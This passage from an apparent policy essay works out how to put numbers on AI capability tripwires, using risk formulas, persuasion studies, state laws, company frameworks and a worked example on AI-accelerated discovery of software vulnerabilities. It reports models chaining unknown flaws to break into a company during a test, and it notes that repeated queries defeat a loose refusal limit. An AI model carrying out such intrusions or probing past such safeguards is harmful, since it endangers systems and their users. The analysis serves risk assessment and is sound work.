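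Another weakness of comparing with an earlier period is that the comparison picks up every change since then, including more researchers and more software to search. For the pace of AI research, Karnofsky accepts this deliberately. His tripwire covers a dramatic acceleration "by any mechanism" compared with 2022–2024, a period he chose because progress was fast and good data exist. For vulnerabilities, he suggests giving researchers early access to a model and seeing whether they find vulnerabilities faster. If other researchers work without the model at the same time, the comparison isolates what the model adds, but it doesn't show whether the world as a whole has become more dangerous.

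The number also has to specify a duration, because a high rate may not last. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), which presents mathematical models of several cyber technologies, compares four ways of finding vulnerabilities. One is a simple automated tool that feeds randomly altered inputs to a program to see what breaks. It stops finding new vulnerabilities after a few months. The other three, including human hunters who earn a bounty for each flaw, still find new ones ten years later. The tool could look many times faster than the humans in its first week but much slower over a year.

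A new AI model may likewise find a backlog of old flaws quickly and then slow down. Whether this burst should trigger the tripwire depends on the threat. A sudden glut of flaws could do great damage in a month if defenders can't patch them quickly enough, so a short burst should be enough to trigger a tripwire for that danger. A tripwire for permanently higher losses should require the faster rate to last longer. But a longer period delays the protections, so a company that waits for six months of data before it acts goes without them for those six months.

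### From risk tolerance to a multiple

The multiple itself should depend on how much added harm people are willing to accept. The simplest version takes three steps. Let B be the harm that cyberattacks of a certain kind cause in an average year without the model. Assume that harm rises in proportion to the number of successful attacks. If AI multiplies successful attacks by m, the yearly harm becomes m × B, and the added harm is (m − 1) × B. If T is the most added harm anyone will tolerate in a year, then (m − 1) × B can be no larger than T, and the largest tolerable multiple is

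m = 1 + T/B.

The 2017 NotPetya attack cost an estimated $10 billion. Suppose one attack of that size happens each decade (an invented rate), so B is $1 billion a year. Someone who would tolerate another $0.5 billion a year should set the multiple at 1.5, and someone who would tolerate another $4 billion a year should set it at 5, even if they agree completely about what the model can do and how attacks work.

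The answer also moves with B, as these invented figures show:

| Baseline harm | Largest multiple if T is $0.5 billion | Largest multiple if T is $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion a year (one $10 billion attack every 20 years) | 2 | 9 |
| $1 billion a year (one every 10 years) | 1.5 | 5 |
| $2 billion a year (one every 5 years) | 1.25 | 3 |

The historical count of very large attacks is too small to show which of these rows is correct. Suppose there had been exactly one $10 billion attack in the past ten years, and that such attacks arrive independently at a steady rate. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run rate would run from about one attack in 400 years to more than five in a decade. With T at $4 billion, the multiple could then be anywhere from about 1.7 to 160. Data on smaller attacks and expert judgement would narrow that range.

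The cost of protections gives a partial basis for choosing T. Under the earlier rule, protections are worth having if they prevent more expected harm than they cost. If they cost C a year and stop a fraction e of the added harm, they meet that rule when e × (m − 1) × B exceeds C, which means m is larger than 1 + C/(e × B). With B at $1 billion and protections that cost $1 billion and stop all of the added harm, the threshold is 2. If they stop only half of it, the threshold is 3. The benefits that people lose to delay are the hardest part of C to estimate.

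One capability may therefore need several thresholds, because a cheap protection is worth adding at a lower multiple than an expensive one. Karnofsky similarly argues that cheaper mitigations require less proof that the risk is likely. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what success at AI safety would involve, thinks that AI systems that increase total output in AI research more than fivefold must be secure against attacks by states with very large resources. That protection is very expensive. Locking down access within the company costs much less and could start well before the fivefold mark.

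The weakest part of the formula is the assumption that harm rises in proportion to attacks. If harm instead grows as the multiple raised to a power k, the limit becomes (1 + T/B)^(1/k). Harm could grow faster than attacks if each extra attack leaves defenders with less time for the next. With k = 2, the limits of 1.5 and 5 fall to about 1.2 and 2.2. Harm could also grow more slowly than attacks, because attackers run out of worthwhile targets, and k = 1/2 would raise the limits to 2.25 and 25.

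Harm might not follow any smooth curve. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a system in which attackers multiply while defenders discover and patch vulnerabilities. Initially, attackers grow at a net rate of 0.15, and defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and patch them at an effective rate of 0.20. The expected total is 34 exploits. When the capability of both sides doubles, attackers grow at 0.55, slightly faster than the new discovery rate of 0.50, and the expected total has no upper limit. Real damage is finite, and the model's rates are assumed, not measured. But near such a boundary, a small error in the inputs produces a large error in the estimated harm. A multiple of 1.5 is therefore easier to defend with a proportional formula than a multiple of 5, which requires more assumptions about conditions that nobody has observed. Better defence can also raise the tolerable multiple,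 since a patched flaw does little damage.

T also has to cover all companies combined. If five companies each decide that $0.5 billion a year is tolerable and each uses all of it, the total is $2.5 billion. With B at $1 billion, attacks would then run at 3.5 times the baseline, even though each company stayed within its own limit of 1.5. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define acceptable risk. A practical reason to agree is that no single company can see or control the total.

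### Harms with no baseline

For a disaster that has never happened, B is close to zero or unknown, so the formula permits almost any multiple. Multiplying a very small risk by ten thousand may leave it small or make it the worst risk in the world. A threshold stated as a success rate works better here, and Karnofsky words his tripwire for basic chemical and biological weapons this way.

Risk tolerance can still inform the choice. If N people a year make a serious attempt, the model raises their chance of success by Δp, and each success does damage D, the added harm is N × Δp × D. The largest tolerable increase in the success rate is therefore

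Δp = T/(N × D).

Suppose one person makes a serious attempt each decade, a success costs $100 billion, and society will tolerate $1 billion a year of added expected harm. The tolerable increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds is then 10 percentage points. This happens to match Karnofsky's example of a 10 percent chance, if the amateur would almost never succeed alone. But the inputs here are invented, and he doesn't derive his figure this way. If a success cost $1 trillion, less than Covid-19 did, the tolerable increase would be one point. To keep the 10 percent figure, society would have to accept $10 billion a year in expected harm or believe that attempts are ten times rarer.

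This is a small version of the method Koessler and colleagues recommend for deriving a tripwire from a risk threshold. They suggest starting with a few important scenarios, since no one can list every way people could misuse a general-purpose technology.

Karnofsky lists several sources for the numbers such a model needs. Panels of specialists and experienced forecasters can estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Laboratory studies can measure how much an expert's advice raises a novice's success rate. Historical cases can show how much damage past attacks did. Analysts can then combine these in a model with explicit assumptions, as economists do when they estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Such models can be sensitive to their assumptions. Estimates of the social cost of carbon, for example, vary a great deal with assumptions about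 the distant future. Governments have used them anyway, because the alternative was to give the damage no value at all.

In a risk estimate, explicit steps matter more than a precise result. In *Ryan Greenblatt's shortform*, a series of short posts on AI safety, Greenblatt guessed that the models available around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year if they had no mitigations. The guess is useful as a statement of scale. He also thought these risks were not "existentially high", and the figure shows how much harm that description can include. But someone who finds 50,000 too high can't tell whether they disagree with him about how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed, or how many people each success would kill.

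### Persuasion per dollar

Karnofsky's tripwire for persuasion counts the effect per dollar, such as the number of people who change their vote or take some other specific action. The acceleration factor becomes a ratio of two ratios:

(effect of AI persuasion ÷ its cost) ÷ (effect of the best existing method ÷ its cost).

AI persuasion poses many possible risks, and he based the tripwire on this one partly because it seemed particularly well suited to a concrete definition and test. Cost can matter as much as skill, since an AI that persuades no better than a human but costs a hundredth as much would let a campaign reach a hundred times as many people. To test for the capability, he would have persuasion experts design the best strategy they can with AI and compare its cost per changed vote with published estimates for methods like television advertising and canvassing.

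The best recent evidence measures only part of this ratio. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In one, AI systems were more than three times as effective as 18 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children. This multiple compares the effects of conversations but leaves out their cost, so it isn't ready to use in a tripwire.

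The choice of which costs to include can change the result by a factor of hundreds. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour. The median conversation in their first experiment lasted 14 minutes, so at that rate a canvasser's time would cost about £33. Suppose the AI's side of the conversation costs 10 pence (an invented figure). If AI is three times as effective, it is then about 1,000 times as cost-effective. But a campaign also has to find someone willing to talk for 14 minutes. If that costs £50 for either method, the total is about £83 for a canvasser and £50 for AI, and AI's advantage falls to a factor of 5. Whether AI has crossed a threshold of 10 would then depend on whether the cost of finding people is included.

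The comparison group also matters, because canvassers may not be the most cost-effective way to raise money or win votes. If a mailing or an online advertisement did ten times as well per pound as canvassers, the AI that did five times as well as them would be only half as cost-effective as the best existing method.

The study's results on political attitudes show how much a multiple of human performance depends on which humans are chosen. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with UK policy positions before and after a conversation. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group who chatted about something unrelated to politics. Ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 percentage points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. AI's effect was about 13 points in each comparison, which makes it 2.7 times as persuasive as the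 online workers, 1.8 times as persuasive as the tournament winners, and 1.6 times as persuasive as the debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI's advantage came largely from volume. AI replied almost instantly with messages of 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than coached debaters. A real campaign would have no reason to slow its AI down, so this is a poor reason to discount the advantage. But the finding suggests that AI would have less of an advantage where people won't read long messages.

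Even a complete measurement of cost-effectiveness would not determine the threshold for persuasion. The formula 1 + T/B requires a baseline harm, and nobody has a credible dollar figure for the damage that manipulation does to elections in an average year. The multiple therefore has to be set by judging directly how large an advantage is tolerable, and whether it matters more if only some campaigns have it.

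### Numbers in laws and company frameworks

The numbers that legislators have written into law mostly describe the size of a disaster. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the harm from a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's legislature used similar figures when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The act, which the state later amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect in January 2027.

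| Source | Harm to people | Economic damage | What the figure is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Defines the catastrophic risks that developers must address |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Defines "critical harm" |
| Karnofsky, 2024 | None given | More than $10 billion if substantially likely; more than $100 billion if the likelihood is nontrivial | Screens candidate tripwires |
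| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Helps decide which capabilities the company tracks |

An attack as costly as NotPetya would do ten times the damage that the two states' thresholds require. The states' lower figures make some sense, because a law that requires a company to describe and report its risks can reasonably cover more events than a policy that might stop development.

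In the weapons formula, these figures set a minimum for D but leave out N and Δp, so none of them is a tripwire. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess their own capability thresholds. Two companies could therefore adopt the same $1 billion definition but choose very different multiples, and both could say they had followed the law. The law does standardize which disasters count, so a company can't avoid the subject by defining catastrophe as something larger.

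Companies that put numbers in their frameworks have sometimes attached them to something easier to measure than a dangerous capability. xAI's August 2025 framework set one limit for safeguards and one for honesty. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biological and chemical weapons, and its rate of dishonest answers on a benchmark called MASK should be below 1 in 2. Anyone with the test questions can check whether a model meets these limits, which is an advantage over a phrase like "significantly help".

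But the first limit concerns the "then" half of an if-then commitment, because it measures whether refusals work, not whether the answers would help anyone build a weapon. It is also less strict than it looks. If a model answers 1 restricted query in 20 and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the answer contains. A company with a tripwire for the capability could set a loose limit for a weak model and a much stricter one for a model that gives expert advice, whereas a single limit for all models stays the same however dangerous their answers are.

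### False precision and vague words

Critics of numerical tripwires can argue from this section's calculations that if reasonable inputs allow any multiple between 1.7 and 160, a framework that specifies 5 appears to rest on knowledge that nobody has. The number can also mislead people, because a company may treat a model at 4.9 as safe even though it is nearly as dangerous as one at 5.1. Employees who want to release a model will look for a count, a baseline or a test that gives 4.9.

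But vague wording only postpones the guess until the company has a finished model and customers waiting. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that setting a limit in advance makes this harder. They concede that companies then have an incentive to skew the risk estimates. If the limit is a multiple, the incentive is to skew a measurement instead. That seems better, because outsiders can repeat a count of vulnerabilities more easily than they can check an estimate of future deaths.

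Vague wording also makes it hard to tell what people disagree about. In his newsletter issue *AI #94*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research. He thought a dramatic acceleration was close to an automatic "singularity", in which AI improves itself out of human control, and he wanted a tripwire that goes off earlier. Neither the sentence he criticised nor his objection says how many times faster research would have to become. Mowshowitz may think that even doubling the pace is too dangerous, or he may read "dramatically" as tenfold and accept a tripwire at twice the pace. If both men had given a number in the main text, readers could tell whether they disagreed about the danger or only about what "dramatically" means.

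The uncertainty is a good reason to publish the inputs along with the number. A reader who expects a $10 billion attack every five years could then redo the calculation and get 3 where the company got 5. It is a weaker reason to go back to "dramatically", which allows an even wider range and gives the reader nothing to recalculate. Numbers help most where people can measure the quantity and the company applying the threshold would gain from a generous reading. Where nobody can measure the quantity, as with the harm from manipulated elections, a number may do little more than make the threshold look rigorous.

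Other industries often handle uncertainty with two limits. Koessler and colleagues describe the approach, which began in UK health and safety law. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable. Between the limits, an operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which typically means until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. For vulnerability discovery, a developer could use the invented figures of 1.5 and 5 as the two limits. It would start adding protections at 1.5, beginning with the cheapest, and at 5 it would not release the model without all of them. An error in either number would do less damage because the response increases gradually. Some of the old vagueness would remain, since critics have long complained that nobody knows exactly what "reasonably practicable" requires.

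## Worked example: a tripwire for faster discovery of software vulnerabilities

Karnofsky describes two ways that dramatically faster discovery of new, high-value vulnerabilities and exploits could do damage. Very valuable attack tools could multiply too fast for defenders to write and distribute patches, or a state could steal a model's weights and privately use the model to find flaws that nobody else knows about. A count of published vulnerabilities could show the first danger but not the second, because nobody publishes a flaw they are saving for an attack. The rate of discovery is therefore mainly a tripwire for the first danger, and preventing the second depends more on how well the developer guards the weights.

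### What faster discovery could cost

The $10 billion NotPetya attack relied mostly on two exploits. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, tried to estimate what would happen if many more people could write exploits that powerful. The paper covers worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, and focuses on those that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data.

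Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it spreads without any action by the user, gives the attacker extensive control of the machine, and works on widely used software. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked several such exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months attackers had used them in NotPetya and in WannaCry, a worm that caused about $1 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti take this as evidence that getting the exploit is the main obstacle to making such worms, since the other steps are much easier.

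In Halstead and Righetti's scenario, an open-weight AI model with no safeguards enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit, if each works alone and full-time for three months. Halstead and Righetti estimated the resulting damage themselves and also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). Each survey round had 17 to 21 respondents.

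| Estimate | Without further AI progress | Effect of the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Historical record, 2009–2025 | Two worms above $1 billion; roughly a 13% chance each year and about $1 billion a year in expected damage | Not applicable |
| Risk model, first major worm only | Varies by group | Adds roughly $1–10 billion a year |
| Survey, chance of a worm that costs at least $10 billion in 2026 | Varies by group | About triples |
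| Survey, total damage from worms in 2026 | Varies by group | Rises two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars |

The historical figure is close to the previous section's hypothetical baseline of $1 billion a year, but the survey suggests a higher one. If "tens of billions" means $20 billion and the rise was fourfold, respondents put the expected damage from worms at about $5 billion a year even without better AI. The previous section's formula for the largest tolerable multiple of harm is 1 + T/B. For someone who tolerates another $4 billion a year, that multiple is 5 with the historical baseline but only 1.8 with the survey's. Respondents may be right that 2026 is more dangerous than the past average, or they may be overestimating the danger, and two worms in 17 years are too few to tell which.

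Halstead and Righetti say their figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude. The groups in the survey mostly agreed on the size of the risk, but respondents had already read an earlier version of the report. The study also isn't fully independent of the tripwire, because Righetti commented on Karnofsky's 2024 paper and Karnofsky gave feedback on the GovAI report.

The survey closed in January 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. The median expert had expected AI to reach the elite-exploit scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative. They don't think the scenario has happened, because when they wrote, Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an open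 model of that strength would meet the scenario's conditions.

### Choosing what to count

To turn Karnofsky's sentence into a tripwire, a company has to decide which flaws are novel, which are high-value, whose discoveries count, and what period to compare them with.

A flaw is novel if the software's maintainers didn't know about it. Novelty matters because a model's training data may describe flaws that were already known. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on old versions of the Firefox browser, the model reproduced a high percentage of known vulnerabilities, but the testers couldn't tell how many came from its training data. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic turned to flaws that nobody had reported. A tripwire should count a flaw only after the maintainers have confirmed that it is real and new to them.

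Severity is the easiest measure of a vulnerability's value. Software companies and researchers list publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and rate most of them from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more is "high", and 9 or more is "critical". The score reflects things like how complex an attack would be and what access an attacker would need first. It doesn't account for how many people use the software, so a flaw in an obscure plug-in can score as high as one in Windows. A company can correct for this by counting only flaws in widely used products.

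Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, includes a list that could be used. It has 21 organisations that make widely used software or hardware, among them Microsoft, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. The choice of which organisations to count makes a large difference. In July 2026 these 21 published about 2,500 high and critical flaws, roughly five times their highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement in April (Epoch AI, 2026). Across all organisations that report to the catalogue, July's total was 5,422, only 1.9 times the highest earlier month. A tripwire set at three times the earlier high would go off on the first count but not on the second.

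Changes in how organisations report flaws can also distort a count. In February 2024 the Linux project gained the right to issue its own entries and began to list thousands of bug fixes, so its count rose even though people were finding flaws at the same rate as before.

The table uses Epoch AI's monthly figures for all organisations. It compares several baselines with October 2026, when those organisations published 8,491 high- and critical-severity flaws.

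| Baseline | High and critical flaws per month | October 2026 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 2022 | 608 | 14 |
| Average for 2024 | 1,464 | 5.8 |
| Average for 2025 | 1,634 | 5.2 |
| July 2026 | 5,422 | 1.6 |

The multiple of 14 is misleading because 41 percent of entries in 2022 had no severity rating, compared with 5 percent in October 2026, which leaves many serious flaws out of the 2022 count. If the unrated entries had the same mix of severities as the rated ones, the multiple would be about 8.7. The 2025 average seems the best baseline, because most entries from that year have ratings and the year ended before Mythos. A baseline that moves forward each quarter would be the worst choice, because comparing October with July would show a rise of only 60 percent.

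The tripwire also has to specify which version of the data it uses. Organisations revise severity ratings after publication, and these revisions raised the earlier record for the 21 organisations from about 440 flaws to about 490. July's total is 5.7 times the old figure but 5.1 times the new one. Whether July crossed a threshold of 5.5 times the record would therefore depend on when the data was downloaded.

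Published counts also arrive late, because researchers by convention disclose a flaw 90 days after finding it or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, whichever comes first. Another weakness is that the counts depend on how hard people are looking. Epoch AI thinks that better tools almost certainly explain some of the increase, but that more interest in finding bugs may explain part of it too. To decide about a model that hasn't been released, a company needs Karnofsky's trial, in which vulnerability researchers get the model early. Published counts can later show whether the trial predicted the size of the effect correctly.

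The final choice is how long the increase must last. Halstead and Righetti recommend that developers setting thresholds look at expected costs over about 6 to 12 months. They expect the danger to be highest between two weeks and three months after a capable model comes out, while users are still installing patches. After 6 to 12 months, defenders start to benefit from new software that its developers checked with AI before selling it. A three-month average suits this pattern because a company that waited for a full year of data would act after the worst period had passed.

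### Allowing for better defence

The basic formula leaves out defence. A flaw is useful to attackers only from the time they can exploit it until users have installed a patch, so harm depends on the length of that window as well as on the number of flaws. Suppose AI multiplies the discovery of high-value flaws by m and multiplies the average window by w. If other things stay the same, harm is then m × w times the baseline, and the condition becomes

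m × w ≤ 1 + T/B.

If defenders don't speed up, w is 1 and the formula is the same as before. If they improve as discovery improves, w falls. For example, if w is 1/√m, the window halves whenever discovery quadruples. Harm then grows only as the square root of discovery, so the largest tolerable m is (1 + T/B)². The window could also grow, because defenders have more flaws than they can handle. If it grows as √m, harm rises as m to the power 1.5.

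| How the window changes | Largest m if 1.5 times the harm is tolerable | Largest m if 5 times the harm is tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks as the square root of discovery | 2.25 | 25 |
| Stays the same | 1.5 | 5 |
| Grows as the square root of discovery | 1.3 | 2.9 |

With a threshold of 25, defenders would have to close windows in a fifth of the time while handling 25 times as many flaws. For example, if users now take 50 days to install a patch, they would have to do it in 10.

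There is some evidence that they can move that fast. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users had installed a patch after around 100 days. Halstead and Righetti think that 90 percent of installations plausibly happen within two weeks to three months for widely used software today. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software in 2021, organisations patched 80 percent of servers within 10 days. But that was an emergency with a small number of flaws, so it is weak evidence about whether the same organisations could keep up that speed every week.

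AI can find flaws and write patches, but it does less to get a hospital or a water company to install them. Halstead and Righetti see this as the main reason to expect more risk in the short term. The risk also depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. A defender who searches first may remove much of what an attacker would have found if both use similar models, but may miss flaws that the attacker finds if they use different models or search in different ways.

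A developer can lower the risk by giving defenders the model first. In the GovAI survey, the median respondent thought a four-month head start before an open release would reduce the risk, though several doubted that four months would be enough. A company that plans such a head start has some reason to set a higher threshold for the later release, but it shouldn't assume a square root until it has seen patching speed up.

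With these choices, a tripwire might read as follows. The model crosses the threshold if, over three months, experienced researchers who use it find at least 1.5 times as many new flaws of high or critical severity in the products of 21 named organisations as similar researchers who use only the tools of 2025. The figure of 1.5 is the lower of the two limits from the previous section, and the upper limit is still 5. Both numbers assume that defence stays as fast as it is now.

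### The Firefox result

Early in 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the code of Mozilla's Firefox browser, chosen because it is one of the most thoroughly tested open-source projects and new flaws are therefore harder to find. The model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports the same numbers, and The Hacker News (2026) lists the other eight as seven moderate and one low.

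Anthropic says the 14 amount to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. That implies Mozilla fixed a little over 70 such flaws that year, or just under three every two weeks. The model alone found 14 in two weeks, about five times that rate, which seems to put it right at the upper threshold.

That result depends on the two-week period. Suppose everyone else kept finding flaws at the 2025 rate, while the model made a single sweep and then found nothing more. The total, including the flaws that other people find, would compare with 2025 like this:

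| Period | Total as a multiple of the 2025 rate |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 6 |
| Three months | 1.8 |
| One year | 1.2 |

Over three months, the same 14 flaws would cross the lower threshold but fall far short of the upper one. Over a year, they would cross neither. If the model had kept finding flaws at the same rate all year, the multiple would have stayed at 6.

Which case is closer to the truth depends on how many flaws the first sweep left. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* argues that software seemed to contain few flaws only because people's tools found them slowly. If so, a first sweep leaves many behind. HackerOne sells vulnerability-finding services, so it has an interest in this view, but the published counts are consistent with it. High and critical flaws across all organisations rose from 5,422 in July 2026 to 7,045 in August, 7,749 in September and 8,491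 in October. If a single model could clear the backlog in a few weeks, the counts should have peaked and then fallen, even allowing for the delay before publication. But companies kept releasing stronger models during those months, and each may have exposed a new backlog.

A stricter definition of "high-value" changes the answer much more. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, but roughly 90 of them did not concern security flaws, according to Axios. Anthropic then asked the model to turn the real vulnerabilities into working exploits. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, the model succeeded in two cases. Both exploits worked only in a test environment from which Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which limits the damage a flaw can do. If the tripwire counted only exploits that work against the complete browser, the model's score would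 be zero.

Karnofsky's wording covers both vulnerabilities and exploits, so a company has to decide whether either one is enough. In this case, a count of vulnerabilities gave the earlier warning. Anthropic said in the same post that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long. *Falsification condition · cyber capability · tested against the evidence*, a personal web page by tzafaar that summarises the companies' own test documents, gives Claude Mythos 5 a score of 88.4 percent on a later Firefox exploitation test, compared with 8.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. If those figures are right, a company that waited for exploits would have had very little time between the first warning and a very capable model.

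The comparison with 2025 also mixes the model's ability with the effort behind it. Anthropic had a team of people running the model and checking its results, and Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send everything it found. Nobody knows how many flaws the same people would have found in two weeks without the model, though it would probably have been far fewer, given that the model found the first one in 20 minutes. Setting a tripwire that puts a value on each doubling requires measuring that difference with a control group.

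### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software. By late May, according to The Hacker News (2026), the project had found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, 6,202 of them in over 1,000 open-source projects.

Those numbers include flaws that nobody had yet checked. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* describes the 10,000 as candidates, of which 1,726 had been confirmed as real and 1,094 as high or critical in severity. Anthropic expected the confirmed number in open-source code to reach nearly 3,900 after the review.

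The multiple therefore depends on how far along this process a flaw must be before it counts. Anthropic's figures of 22 May came about a month and a half after the announcement on 7 April. At the 2025 average, organisations would have published about 2,450 high and critical flaws in that time. The table adds each Glasswing count to this baseline.

| What counts as a discovery | Flaws | Total as a multiple of the 2025 rate |
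|---|---|---|
| Everything the project reported as high or critical | 10,000 | 5.1 |
| Reported as high or critical in open-source software | 6,202 | 3.5 |
| Expected to be confirmed in open-source software | 3,900 | 2.6 |
| Confirmed so far | 1,094 | 1.4 |

With thresholds of 1.5 and 5, the same six weeks of work could cross both, only the lower one, or neither, depending on which row is used. The figures are rough because the baseline counts published flaws while the Glasswing figures count discovered ones, and some of the searching began before the announcement. Still, the choice of what to count affects the result more than most plausible errors in the baseline would. The third row is probably the best for a tripwire, because the first includes false alarms and the last partly measures how many reviewers Anthropic had hired. A company could check a random sample of the candidates and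 apply the share that proved real to the rest.

Shostack + Friends Blog used the same figures to calculate a true-positive rate of about 17 percent (3,900 of 23,019 findings). This rate understates accuracy, because it counts real flaws of moderate severity as failures. It is a fair measure of workload, though, since people have to sort through about six findings to get one serious flaw.

Data on patches are relevant to w, the length of the window. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of them (6 percent). Of the roughly 530 high and critical flaws, it knew of patches for 75 (about 14 percent). Glasswing had been running for only about six weeks, so these shares would have been low even if maintainers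 had worked fast. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they had very little spare capacity, and some asked it to slow its disclosures because they needed more time to design patches.

The window can grow quickly when reports increase but the capacity to patch stays fixed. For example, a volunteer project might receive 10 serious reports a month and be able to fix 10. If reports triple to 30, the project falls 20 further behind each month. After half a year it has 120 unfixed flaws, and the wait for a new report to be fixed has grown from almost nothing to a year. A threshold set on the assumption that the window will shrink would be badly wrong for this project.

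An unpatched flaw does no harm while only its finder and the maintainers know about it, so a slow response to Glasswing isn't itself a disaster. The danger comes when attackers get similar models and can find the flaws still waiting to be patched. The time defenders have therefore depends on how quickly such models spread.

Large companies seem better able to keep up. Mozilla had fixed most of the Firefox flaws by the end of February, in its next major release. Microsoft's September 2026 update fixed roughly 972 vulnerabilities, a record (Schneier, 2026). A single number for all software doesn't reflect this difference, so a lower threshold for flaws in volunteer-run projects might make sense. A separate threshold would be awkward to apply, though, because commercial products often contain open-source code, and a flaw in a small library can end up in software from all 21 organisations on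 Epoch AI's list.

Anyone who wants to apply a tripwire to these results has to rely heavily on Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, a comment on the May figures, the security expert Schneier (2026) said there was something "fishy" about the data and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, but that reason doesn't apply to totals. It could publish how many findings of each severity it had checked, how it chose them, and how many days each patch took, without helping attackers. Without this information, an outsider can't tell which row of the table is right.

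### Company thresholds that use no rate

Companies have generally avoided these problems by basing thresholds on what a model can do, not on how much faster it makes people. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that would be useful in real operations. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

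A threshold of this kind needs no baseline year, and a backlog can't distort it. Clear demonstrations against real, well-defended systems would mostly settle whether a model has crossed it, though people could still dispute how many systems are "many" and how good a defence has to be. A larger weakness is that the threshold covers only models that work without human help. A model that makes a skilled attacker 20 times faster, but needs that attacker for one difficult step, would trigger Karnofsky's tripwire but would not meet the first Critical definition, however much harm it enabled.

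OpenAI's next models show how much depends on completing the whole task. The tzafaar page reports that OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 below Critical because the model produced parts of an exploit but no complete chain. It adds that Anthropic similarly placed Mythos 5 in the first of its own cyber tiers, not the second, because the model could not get all the way through a well-defended simulation of an industrial control network. Then in late July, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test by chaining together at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. Astra's Critical designation followed about a month later.

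A rate can also miss events like the break-in. Three new flaws were enough for models to get into another company's systems on their own, but they would not stand out in a month when organisations published 5,422 serious ones. A rate would have been more useful in the spring, when discovery was accelerating and no model had publicly done anything as dramatic.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework set a critical level at significant help with high-impact cyberattacks that cuts their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. This was a ratio like Karnofsky's, but for money instead of time. The September 2025 version dropped the factor and referred to enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. A tenfold saving on a harmless attack rightly doesn't meet the newer threshold, but this is a risk threshold, so the company has to estimate harm to apply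 it.

The scenario in the GovAI report falls between a rate and a description. It gives a number, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers in three months, and specifies the outcome. Unlike any of the company thresholds, it also comes with an estimate of damage, with a central range of $1–10 billion. Someone who would tolerate only another $0.5 billion of damage a year should reject an unprotected release in that scenario anywhere in that range, while someone who would tolerate $4 billion might accept one in the lower part of it.

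Testing for it would be slow and expensive, since a company would have to hire dozens of hackers for three months and give them safe targets as hard as the real ones. Counting new vulnerabilities takes far less time, and people need to find a flaw before they can exploit it. A developer could use the count as the first alarm and run the trial with hackers only if discovery passes 1.5 times the 2025 rate.

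## Worked example: a tripwire for faster AI research

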